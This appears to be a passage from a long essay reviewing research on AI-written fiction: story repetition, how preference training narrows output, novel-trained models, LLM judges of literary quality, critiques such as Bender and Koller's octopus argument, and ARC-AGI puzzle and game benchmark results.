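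To measure such repetition, the researchers cut stories into short segments and had the model write 20 new continuations from each earlier point in the story. For each event in the original, GPT-4 checked what share p of the continuations contained a similar one. The event scores −ln p, so rarer events score higher. Continuations that begin early in the story count for more, because a match there is stronger evidence of repetition. An event found in half of the continuations scores 0.7, and one found in only 1 of 20 scores 3.0. In a published example, events with no match score 13.8.

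Across 100 stories, human writing scored well above stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta. The two models' stories also repeated each other. LLaMA-3's stories scored nearly as low against GPT-4's continuations as against LLaMA-3's own, with a difference of 0.6 or 1.6 points depending on the collection, whereas human stories scored more than 6 points higher. The machine stories also had a pacing problem. After a surprising event, the next segment would be predictable again because the model resolved the event too quickly.

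The method favours the human writers, however, because it compares a person's story only with what a machine would have written, and never with what other people would have. The continuations were also generated with a sampling setting that discards the less likely tokens, which makes a model's output more repetitive. Both models are now obsolete.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, fixed the first of these weaknesses and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum, each with two human-written stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models each write two stories per prompt. Judges then read three stories on the same prompt and decided which of two was closer in plot to the third.

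Human judges did this for 100 sets of three. When the third story was machine-written, they picked a story by a different model over a person's 91% of the time. Even when the third story was by a person, they picked the machine's story over another person's 73% of the time. That figure comes from only 11 sets, but an automatic method that agreed with the human judges in 82% of cases gave similar results over 53,240 sets. It matched machine stories with human ones 9% to 17% of the time, depending on the model, and human stories with other human ones 31% of the time.

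A person's story is more like a machine's than like another person's, possibly because human stories on a prompt scatter in all directions around a typical story, while machine stories stay close to it. A human story would then usually be closer to the typical one than to another human story, which may differ from the typical one in the opposite direction. The strongest models fit this explanation best. Small models also wrote stories that were much alike, but theirs were further from anything people wrote.

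Both teams deliberately ignored characters' names, so their results concern similar events, not repeated surnames. The results also don't show how alike machine-written novels are. A 250-word story has little room to do more than develop its prompt in the obvious way, although the people on Reddit had no more room than the models.

Simple remedies did little to make machine stories more varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier machine stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories were still far more like one another than like human ones. Letting a model reason before it wrote made no consistent difference. For one story, Xu and colleagues generated 100 candidates for every segment and kept the most unusual one, which took 2,000 times as many calls to the model. The story became more interesting, but on a finer version of the measure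 it still scored 6.4 points below a human story for the same prompt.

### How preference training narrows the output

A pretrained model should not behave like this. Next-token training penalises narrow output, so its stories ought to vary about as much as the corpus does. The adversarially trained generators of 2018 lost variety in a contest with a discriminator, which these models never had. Preference training offers a better explanation, and a made-up version of the policeman's scene shows how it works:

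1. After pretraining, the model varies. In 40% of its stories the policeman gives directions, in 30% he walks the man to the station, and in 30% he refuses to help.
2. Readers compare pairs of stories. A slight majority, 55%, prefers directions to the walk, and 60% prefer directions to the refusal.
3. A reward model converts these votes into scores. In the usual formula, the probability that readers prefer story A to story B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Directions therefore score ln(55/45), or 0.20, more than the walk and ln(60/40), or 0.41, more than the refusal.
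4. Training pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original predictions. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

With a weak penalty of β = 0.1, the score differences are multiplied by ten before they go into the exponential. The refusal keeps only e^(−4.05), or 1.7%, of its weight relative to directions:

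| What the policeman does | Before | Readers who prefer it to directions | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives directions | 40% | – | 90% | 47% |
| Walks with the man | 30% | 45% | 9% | 29% |
| Refuses to help | 30% | 40% | 1% | 24% |

Four readers in ten preferred the refusal, but it has almost disappeared, and the chance that two stories share an ending has risen from 34% to 81%. Variety fell, though nobody asked for less of it, because the procedure treats a divided vote as a score to maximise, and the best way to do that is to give the winning answer nearly every time. With β = 1, most of the variety survives, so how much is lost depends on a setting that developers choose. In practice, they also stop training before it reaches the theoretical optimum.

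The example also explains why changing the sampling settings doesn't solve the problem. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested three successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first had learned only to imitate good responses, the second had also gone through preference training, and the third had added reinforcement learning. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1, the first version's rate of matching its own stories fell from 99% to 77%. The later versions' rates hardly changed, presumably because those versions had little variety left for a higher temperature to bring out. Of the ten models in the main comparison, the first version also wrote the stories that were least similar to one another.

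This is suggestive, but it comes from a single small model. The researchers left out the version before any post-training because it could not write a coherent story of the required length, so they have no measure of how varied the stories were before post-training. Even the earliest version they tested wrote stories much closer to other machines' than to people's, so learning to imitate model answers may already remove some of the variety. Other researchers they cite disagree about whether post-training makes text more or less novel. Damani and colleagues' experiment is cleaner evidence, because training one model on a judge's verdicts alone made its stories more alike.

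### Training a model on 6,000 novels

If assistant training flattens fiction, a developer could start with a model that hasn't had that training and train it on novels. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. They work for Pageshift Entertainment, a company in this business, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

Published novels come without their authors' plans, so the company used language models to reconstruct plans for about 6,000 out-of-copyright books. The models divided each chapter into scenes and summarised the scenes, then the chapters, and finally the whole book, including its story arcs, characters and style. A model also wrote a request that a user might have made for each book. By default, it kept producing the same phrasing and layout, so the researchers had to pick the length and style of each request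 at random.

Training then ran in the opposite direction. Given only the request, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to write the plan for the book, then the plan for each chapter, and then the original text. About 39% of the training tokens were plans. The plans are summaries of finished books and contain none of an author's false starts, but they show the model how a premise can grow into chapters.

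Zierstek and colleagues tested the model on first chapters for 360 new requests. Another language model extracted facts such as a character's goals and the questions left open, mostly from the first twelve paragraphs, and fixed rules decided whether the chapter passed each of seven tests. The table gives the percentage of chapters that passed:

| Test | Novel-trained model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of three open models |
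|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set-up becomes a live problem | 34.4 | 18.9 | 22.8 | 43.7 |
| The same goal stays active | 31.4 | 18.6 | 37.8 | 44.0 |
| A blocked goal leads to a response | 74.0 | 25.3 | 51.4 | 63.8 |
| The mystery remains unresolved | 32.3 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 15.9 |
| The initial situation is clear | 80.3 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
| The point of view is under control | 88.5 | 86.9 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
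| Background comes when it is needed | 15.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 14.2 |

The company claims that its novel-trained model outperforms both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. The model beats GPT-5.5 on all seven tests but Claude Opus 4.8 on only four. Two of the open models in the appendix, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, also beat GPT-5.5 on all seven, and neither specializes in novels. Among all the models, the company's comes first on three tests.

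The model's clearest success is leaving a mystery unresolved. Zierstek and colleagues suggest that assistants do badly on this test because they have learned to answer questions and clear up doubts, whereas a first chapter should raise questions and hold back the answers. That is plausible, and the model's lead on this test is large. But passing these tests doesn't show that a chapter is well written. The scores come from rules, not readers, and the comparison includes no human-written chapters, so nobody knows how often a good novel would pass.

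The model is much weaker over long distances. On original stories, its short preview of a book scored 94% for following the user's request, but its plan scored 54% for following the preview, and its first chapter scored 39% for following the plan. In a separate test of chapters against their own chapter plans, the score fell from 73% in the first chapter to 51% in the last one tested. If a text becomes long enough, the model starts repeating itself and can't recover. Zierstek and colleagues admit that this prevents it from reliably finishing books at the full length it trained on.

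The model left out much of what its plan required, even though it drew on the plan. When the researchers examined its attention as it wrote a chapter, about half went to the current chapter and the rest to earlier material, including the plan.

### How far to trust a judge of literary quality

Zierstek and colleagues used rules because they think language models cannot reliably tell good writing from bad. Many results on machine fiction depend on language models as judges, including the high marks NSTAgent's novels received for literary quality.

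Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, measured how often model judges agree with people. Their benchmark has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, each pair written for the same Reddit prompt, and the correct answer is the story with more upvotes. They kept a pair only if that story was posted later, so that it had not won by having more time to collect votes. They also balanced the lengths, because the longer story had won about 65% of the time.

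Random guessing would be right half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, was right 73% of the time, and small open models were right 56% to 60% of the time. The researchers then trained judges on nearly 44,000 further pairs. The best reached 78%, though it had only 8 billion parameters. Having a trained judge write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%, although written reasoning usually helps in mathematics.

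An accuracy of 73% is good enough to compare two systems over many stories if the errors are random. Suppose readers prefer system A's stories to system B's 60% of the time. A judge that is right 73% of the time will choose A in 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 of cases, or about 55%. This understates the difference but ranks the systems correctly. If the judge is biased toward one system's style, however, adding more stories will not correct the result. A verdict on a single story will be wrong about a quarter of the time.

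The judges also predict something narrower than literary quality. When Fein and colleagues read a sample of the winning stories, they found many twists, punchlines and bits of wordplay, which one would expect to do well on Reddit. The MFA writers and the graduates in Chakrabarty and colleagues' test gave opposite verdicts on the same chatbot passages, so a judge that predicted one group well would often be wrong about the other. The stories in the benchmark average 550 words, so success at choosing between them does not show that a judge can assess a novel.

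Using such a judge as the reward in training would bring back the problem of the policeman. If the judge reaches 78% accuracy by favoring the twists that Reddit users like, the trained model will put a twist in every story.

### Two explanations of flat prose

One explanation is that flat prose is a limit of learning from text. A program that predicts what usually comes next will write what people usually write, and good fiction is unusual. The other explanation is that flat prose comes from training a model to be an assistant, which teaches it to be clear, helpful and agreeable to most people.

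The first is mistaken because a predictor learns the whole range of possible continuations, not just the likeliest one. If one writer in a hundred would produce something like Kafka's ending, a good predictor should do so in about one attempt in a hundred. The fine-tuning experiment is also hard to reconcile with a limit of this kind. Fine-tuning kept GPT-4o's network the same and trained it further to predict human text. Experienced writers chose its work a quarter of the time before this training and more than half the time afterward.

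The experiment leaves open a weaker version of the first explanation, that a model might be able to reproduce any voice in its corpus and still never arrive at a new one. Every passage imitated an existing author whom people had chosen. The human writers were imitating too, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have had the advantage with a voice of their own. Nor did anyone check whether the fine-tuned models' stories varied. Each model might have imitated an author such as Atwood very well while writing the same few scenes repeatedly.

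Assistant training does not explain everything either. General-purpose models came first on four of the seven tests that Zierstek and colleagues ran. Their own model started without assistant training, apart from some traces they suspect in its pretraining data, and it still strayed from its plans. It is small, and a larger one might keep to its plans better, but assistant training can't be blamed for the model's trouble with structure. Some of that training may even be useful for writing novels, because following an outline means following instructions given several thousand words earlier. The post-training that makes a chatbot explain a mystery too soon probably also makes it better at that.

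## Arguments that text prediction cannot produce understanding

Some critics think machine fiction has a more basic problem than assistant training, which is that the models learn from text at all. LeCun's argument about compounding errors concerns how long a model can go without a mistake. Three other arguments, from 2020 and early 2021, concern what a model could ever learn from prediction. GPT-3 was the newest evidence at the time, and later models have since provided tests of all three.

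### Fletcher on cause and effect

The most sweeping of the three came from a professor of story science at Ohio State University. Angus Fletcher (2021), in *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*, claimed to prove that computers can't write even the clumsiest fairy tale and never will. His proof has four premises:

1. A computer's processor works through logical equations of the form "A equals Z".
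2. An equation means the same in reverse, so it can express a correlation between A and Z but not the idea that A causes Z.
3. A neuron passes signals in one direction only, which allows a brain to think that A causes Z.
4. A story is a chain of causes and effects.

Fletcher concluded that brains can write stories and computers can't. He gives the example of Bob, who buys toothpaste and then a toothbrush. According to Fletcher, a computer can find that the two purchases go together, but not that Bob made both because he wanted clean teeth.

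In *What the Rise of AI Means for Narrative Studies*, Chun and Elkins (2022) replied that Fletcher's criticism applied to symbolic AI, an older approach based on hand-written rules of logic that researchers had largely abandoned. They wrote that AI's role in narrative studies was "not a question of if but of when". They are right about the history, but Fletcher could answer that a neural network still runs on a processor made of logic gates.

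His second and third premises are easier to attack. William Benzon, on his blog New Savanna (2022), pointed out that signals in a processor also travel one way, from the inputs to the result. One-way order also isn't enough for causation, since night always follows day but day doesn't cause night. Benzon doubted that computers would ever handle stories as fluently as people do, but he didn't attribute this to their circuits.

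A computer can also calculate the difference that Fletcher says it can't grasp. Suppose half of all shoppers want clean teeth. Of these, 80% buy toothpaste and 80% buy a toothbrush, each independently of the other. Among the remaining shoppers, both figures are 10%. Then:

P(toothbrush | toothpaste) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.72

P(toothbrush | do(toothpaste)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

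The first line is the share of toothpaste buyers who also buy a toothbrush. The second is the share of shoppers who would buy a toothbrush if the shop gave everyone toothpaste, which would not change who wants clean teeth. The second calculation requires information about what causes what, and sales figures alone don't contain it. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whom Fletcher cites in support of his view.

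The harder question is whether a language model can learn from text which of two things causes the other. Text has an advantage over sales figures because people write causes down. A novelist may explain why Bob went to the shop and what happened when his wife hid the toothpaste. A model that learns to predict such sentences picks up many causal claims at second hand. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can apply them to a new case, and the design of logic gates doesn't settle the question.

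Fletcher's conclusion has failed as a prediction. He wrote that machine text lacks coherent plots and comprehensible characters, but the novel Claude wrote for David Corn has both. He did not change his mind after ChatGPT appeared. According to the notes for an episode of Singularity's podcast *The Feedback Loop*, he thinks our expectations of ChatGPT amount to "a human-guided prank". If a coherent novel would count only as a better prank, his argument no longer predicts anything readers can check.

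Elkins, Chun's co-author, has since moved some way towards Fletcher's position, for different reasons. In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (2026), she argues that events in a plot must surprise readers when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. Elizabeth and Darcy look like an impossible couple at the start of *Pride and Prejudice* but obviously suit each other by the end. In her view, a model that writes forwards has no way to work back from an intended effect. She adds that it can't revise its attention weights when a later event shows that an early detail mattered.

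The claim about attention is only partly right. The model computes a token's key and value once and never updates them, so it can't reinterpret the scene in which the widow hides the key. But for each new token, the model computes new weights over all the earlier ones. When the son needs the key in chapter 20, the model can give the clock in chapter 1 most of the weight, even if it gave the clock almost none in between. It can also write a note about what the early scene now means, as models do when they reason before answering.

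Elkins also cites NoCha, a 2024 benchmark in which models judge claims about novels. Models scored 59.8% on claims that could be decided from a single sentence and 41.6% on claims that depended on the whole book. That gap supports her argument, but the models are old, and she finds it hard to imagine that the limits are permanent. She cites another experiment, by Tian and colleagues, in which giving models explicit information about story arcs and turning points improved their performance by more than 40%.

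### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3's grasp of the world

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, based their case on GPT-3's answers. Their argument runs:

1. GPT-3's English is grammatical, but its continuations of everyday scenes are often absurd.
2. GPT-2 had the same weaknesses, and a hundred times more training data helped only a little.
3. The weaknesses remain because such models learn how words relate to other words, and nothing about how words relate to the world.

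They concluded that more data would make models more fluent without making them intelligent enough to trust.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published six of GPT-3's failures. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3's continuation was "You are now dead." In another, the narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's, hasn't picked them up, and asks where they are. GPT-3's output was "I have a lot of clothes." The second failure is more relevant to novels, because a model that can't keep track of clothes for one sentence is unlikely to keep track of a key for 20 chapters.

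GPT-3's answer about the juice is less foolish than it looks, because the model's task was to continue a text, and this text reads like the set-up for a poisoning. Writers seldom mention that a character sniffed a drink and couldn't smell it unless something is wrong with the drink, so a reader of detective stories might also expect a death. Marcus and Davis conceded that the model might produce entertaining surrealist fiction.

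Marcus and Davis also found a version of the question that GPT-3 got right. In it, they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and some are not, and offered two answers, "dangerous" and "safe". One right answer out of two options is weak evidence of knowledge, because guessing would be right half the time. Optimists would still take it as proof that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, which is a fair complaint about GPT-3 as a product.

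Chat models from GPT-4 onwards normally answer both questions correctly. This alone is weak evidence, because the article has been on the web since 2020 and later models may have trained on it. Scores on larger tests have also improved. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of an everyday scene. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored 79.3% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 95.3% in 2023, while people score about 95.6%. Models may have trained on some of those questions too, but that is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Dou and colleagues also found fewer violations of common sense in GPT-3's paragraphs than in GPT-2's.

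The second premise therefore looks wrong, at least for short scenes. Scale doesn't explain all of the improvement, since GPT-4 had post-training that the original GPT-3 lacked. The complaint about reliability is harder to dismiss, because a model that is right 95% of the time can still make enough errors to spoil a book.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

Marcus and Davis's third premise, about words and the world, has a more careful version. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of text could teach a model what words mean. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) The claim grew out of a Twitter dispute in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, and the paper won an award at its conference. The argument is short:

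1. Meaning is the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate by it.
2. A system trained only to predict strings of text gets the language without the intentions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two things from only one of them.
4. So such a system can't learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well. When the islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can offer general praise. Then a bear attacks, and the islander, who has only a few sticks, asks how to fight it off. The octopus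 can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable.

One reply is that the octopus in Bender and Koller's story has too little to read. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2 and got useless advice. Current chat models give sensible advice because people have written a lot about bears. The octopus had only two people's messages, so it lacked text as well as experience. Bender and Koller could answer that passing on advice from people who have met bears isn't the same as understanding it. But then the missing understanding no longer shows in the text, so it can't explain why a text is bad.

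A second reply is to reject the definition of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Most people have never seen a mutiny but know what one is because they can connect it with captains, orders, grievances and hangings, and a model can learn those connections from text. Colours and pains are harder to explain this way, because someone who knows only that red is the colour of blood and warmer than blue seems to be missing something.

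An experiment also counts against the third premise. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A second, simple network could still identify what was on each square from the transformer's internal numbers, with an error rate of about 2%. When the researchers altered those numbers to match a different position, the transformer began to predict moves that were legal in the new position. It had used only the moves to recover the unseen board positions that produced them.

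The Othello experiment shows that training on form can produce more than a list of which forms tend to follow which others. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and losing a game hurts nobody, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn what grief is.

The argument also covers fewer systems than it once did. *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only on predicting strings. Many current models also learn from images, from people's preferences and from programs that check their answers, so the second premise no longer describes them exactly. It is debatable whether people's rankings of two answers provide enough information about what speakers intend.

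Even if Bender and Koller's argument is sound, it may give no reason to expect incoherent novels. The widow, the clock and the key exist only in the text, and a novelist has to keep their relations to one another consistent. A system might do that perfectly without connecting the word "clock" to any real clock.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

People often sum up these arguments by saying that language models do "mere pattern matching". This claim is hard to test on finished text, because a good imitation of planning reads like planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time, to see how it completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

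If the model worked only one word ahead, it would start the second line without regard to the rhyme and look for a suitable word when it reached the end. If it planned, some trace of "rabbit" should be present before the line began. The researchers checked in three steps:

1. They trained a substitute network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using about 30 million "features". Each feature is a number that rises in the presence of something a person can often recognise, such as a particular word or sound.
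2. They traced which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the next word.
3. They returned to the original model, turned chosen features up or down, and had it write the line again.

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

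The third step matters most because the first two could have found a feature that happened to be active but had no effect. Changing the planned word changed the words that led up to it. A memorised couplet can't explain that, since the researchers chose "green" and the model wrote a new line leading to it.

This is compatible with training on one token at a time, because the correction for a missed "rabbit" also adjusts the calculations at the line break. Training therefore rewards the model for working out early what will help later. The term "next-token prediction" describes how developers score the model, not how far ahead its calculations reach.

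The evidence has limits. The substitute network only approximates the real one, and Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They naturally published cases where it worked. But one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a text predictor can't plan at all.

Planning a novel is much harder than planning that rhyme. The second line has seven words, and a 100,000-word book is about 14,000 times as long. Very few words rhyme with "grab it", so the model had only a handful of endings to consider and could test each by sound. A novelist has no such list of endings to choose from. She may also decide halfway through that the murderer should be someone else, and then she has to change the plan and everything that pointed to the original murderer.

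Training also rewards the two kinds of planning very differently, because choosing a rhyme early helps within a few words, while preparing an ending helps only a whole novel later, if at all. For a book, a model may do better to write out its plan, as NSTAgent makes it do, than to hold the whole plot in its internal calculations.

### A case from long novels in 2026

*A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, updates the case from fiction. Its author is an engineering undergraduate in China who first worked out eight layers on which to judge long novels, from the feel of the prose to what a reader remembers years later. The essay argues as follows:

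1. A long novel needs a narrator who controls information, characters with inner lives, a plot that moves through phases, and convictions of its own.
2. Language models fail at these things over long stretches.
3. The failures have a common root, which is that a model has no life to draw on and learns only from text in which other people have already put theirs into words.
4. More text and larger models don't supply a life.
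5. So scale alone is unlikely to produce good long novels.

The second premise is the most useful part because it covers failures that a count of contradictions would miss. A passage meant to build suspense gives away the answer halfway through. A writer using an unreliable narrator has to keep what happened separate from what the narrator believes happened, but in machine-written text the two get mixed up until the narrator knows something he shouldn't. Events follow one another without forming stages, so the book becomes "an indefinitely extended middle".

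The author is open about where each claim comes from:

| Claim about models | What the essay bases it on |
|---|---|
| They reveal what they should withhold | The author's reading |
| They can't keep up an unreliable narrator | The author's reading |
| Their plots lack phases | The author's reading, with Bai and colleagues' finding on output length as a possible cause |
| They lose track of what characters believe about each other's beliefs | The author's reading, and a 2024 benchmark with mixed results |
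| Their fiction lacks conviction | The author's reading, and a 2023 study of chatbots that flatter users |

The three claims that matter most for narrative structure rest on one person's reading, and the essay doesn't name the models or books. The studies are from 2024 or earlier, and none tested a complete machine-written novel. The author admits to being furthest from the research on conviction and asks readers for corrections.

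In tests by Zierstek and colleagues, the leading assistants seldom left a mystery open in a first chapter, which fits the author's impression that models give things away. But the much smaller novel-trained model left one open far more often, although it had no more life experience, which suggests that assistant training is a large part of the cause. The evidence on output length also counts against the essay, which attributes the limit to models never having lived. Bai and colleagues lifted that limit with a simple fix, adding more training examples.

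The essay's claim about phases is better supported, since even the novel-trained model strayed far from its own plans. None of the long-fiction tests described in earlier sections measured unreliable narrators, but such a test would be easy to design. A scaffold could keep one record of what happened and another of what the narrator believes, and readers could check whether the novel maintains the difference through the last chapter.

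The third premise is the weakest. A common root would explain the failures, but so would several separate causes, including preference training, a shortage of visible plans in the corpus and the small reward for remembering distant facts. Human novelists also write convincingly about murders they haven't committed and centuries they never saw, relying mostly on reading. They do, however, draw on their own experience of fear or shame, which a model lacks. The author says the most direct objection is that rich enough text could stand in for such experience, and asks for a strong argument for it.

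The essay also limits most of its claims to "ordinary generation" without outside planning, and acknowledges that scaffolds or new designs might supply some of what is missing. It therefore argues that scale will not be enough, which is a narrower claim than that no text predictor could write a good novel.

### From a bad novel to a missing ability

All these arguments use failures as evidence of what a model lacks. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, warned against doing this too quickly in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. A child who understands numbers may fail an arithmetic test because the questions use long words. Psychologists look for such obstacles before they conclude that the child doesn't understand numbers, and Firestone argued that researchers should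 do the same when they test machines.

He and a colleague had earlier studied images that computers misread, such as patterns of coloured static that an image-recognition program labels as a particular animal. When people had to guess which label the program had chosen, they did much better than chance. The program's mistakes looked alien partly because it was forced to pick a label.

In several cases, a critic would have been wrong to infer from flaws in machine fiction that the model lacked an ability. Sampling settings made GPT-2 repetitive, training on short answers kept chat models brief, and GPT-4o's prose had chatbot habits until fine-tuning removed them.

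However, the distinction between ability and performance can be used to excuse any failure, because a defender can always say that the model has the ability but didn't show it. The claim needs a named obstacle and a test that removes it. If the failure then disappears, the problem was performance, but if it persists, a missing ability becomes more likely. By that standard, the evidence on story structure gives defenders less support, because models given NSTAgent's list of promises still dropped plot elements, and the older models that Ahuja and colleagues tested missed plot holes even when they had the whole story.

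A further problem is that most people couldn't write a good novel either. Suppose one adult in a hundred could, and that a generally intelligent machine would be no more likely to succeed than a random adult. A machine without general intelligence would, let's say, always fail. Someone who starts out undecided and then reads a bad novel by the machine should put the chance that it is generally intelligent at:

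(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.497

The bad novel lowers the estimate from 50% to 49.7%. A critic can object that a language model isn't like a random adult, because it has read more than any novelist and can keep producing fluent sentences indefinitely. If half the people with those advantages could write a good novel, the estimate would fall to 33%, a real change but far from proof.

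A machine-written novel that loses track of its own events is stronger evidence of a missing ability than one that is dull. An ordinary person's novel may also be dull and badly paced, so those faults are weak evidence, but a person is unlikely to forget after ten pages that the hero's sister has died.

Good novels are equally uncertain evidence of understanding, because they could come from a narrow skill. The literary scholar Ted Underwood has pointed out that the rapid progress of recent years began with models learning to imitate vast and varied collections of text and images, not with the discovery of a core of general intelligence from which particular skills followed. A system trained this way could become very good at romances, with their familiar obstacles and reconciliations, and still fail at a kind of plot that nobody had written before.

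## The same kind of model on puzzles, mathematics and software

New puzzles are a good test of whether text prediction has a limit, because their answers are either right or wrong, while an original plot is hard to score. Mathematics and software are also useful tests because they require long stretches of consistent work, as a novel does, and that work can be checked reliably.

### Puzzles designed against memorisation

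Chollet published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A typical task gives three pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, and then a fourth input. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing output. In one task, a diagonal line in the input continues across the output until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off.

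The answer must be right in every cell, and the test-taker gets three attempts. The median grid is about 9 by 10 cells, and each cell can be any of ten colours, so someone who knew only the answer's size would have to choose among 10^90 grids.

Every task has its own rule, and Chollet kept some tasks private, so a developer can't train a model on the answers. The tasks involve no language or facts about the world, only ideas that people seem to have from early childhood, for example that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that a shape can be symmetrical or inside another. Training on the whole internet should therefore give a model little advantage.

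Programs made very little progress on it for several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The best result in a 2024 competition was 55.5%, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that competition, concluded that "New ideas are still needed to build AGI." The report also noted that simple search could have reached 49% in 2020, so a method that few people would call intelligent could have solved nearly half the tasks.

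Language models did much better on the tests once they became reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the organisation that now runs the tests, describes this change and reports that the newest base models, which answer without such reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. These results are some of the best evidence for premise 4 in its narrow sense, which covers only larger networks trained on next-token prediction.

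High scores on the early puzzles have since become harder to interpret. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms and train on those, millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models have had such practice, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of plain numbers. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This matches ARC's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Chollet had written in 2019 that a good test should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, but his own puzzles were less resistant to this than he had hoped.

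### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random play for a million steps to make sure that luck alone would not win any level after the first. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so trying everything lowers it, while thinking between moves has no effect.

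People can solve all the games, but frontier systems scored below 1% at release. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50% according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the program that connected it to the games.

### What the two scores measure

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The network is the same in both. Runs with the adapter cost about $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard set-up. These are the scores at four of the six reasoning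 settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard set-up. With reasoning switched off, the adapter presumably has little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably comes from how it handles the game's history. Astra could evidently work out the games, but it often lost track of them when it had only its own notes. NSTAgent's novelist is in a similar position at the start of each chapter, when it has the outline and the record but must search for anything else.

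Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the comparison itself, notes that Sol's score came from the Standard set-up. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that set-up, which is still a large improvement. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that Sol's scores tripled when its reasoning was preserved and its context condensed. If the 7.8% also tripled, Sol would have scored about 23%, so context management alone does not explain Astra's result.

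The 62.7% score is better for ranking models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The 99.9% score is more relevant to whether a network that writes one token at a time can learn unfamiliar rules at all. The adapter's features can serve any long task, whereas Wan and Chen designed NSTAgent's record for stories.

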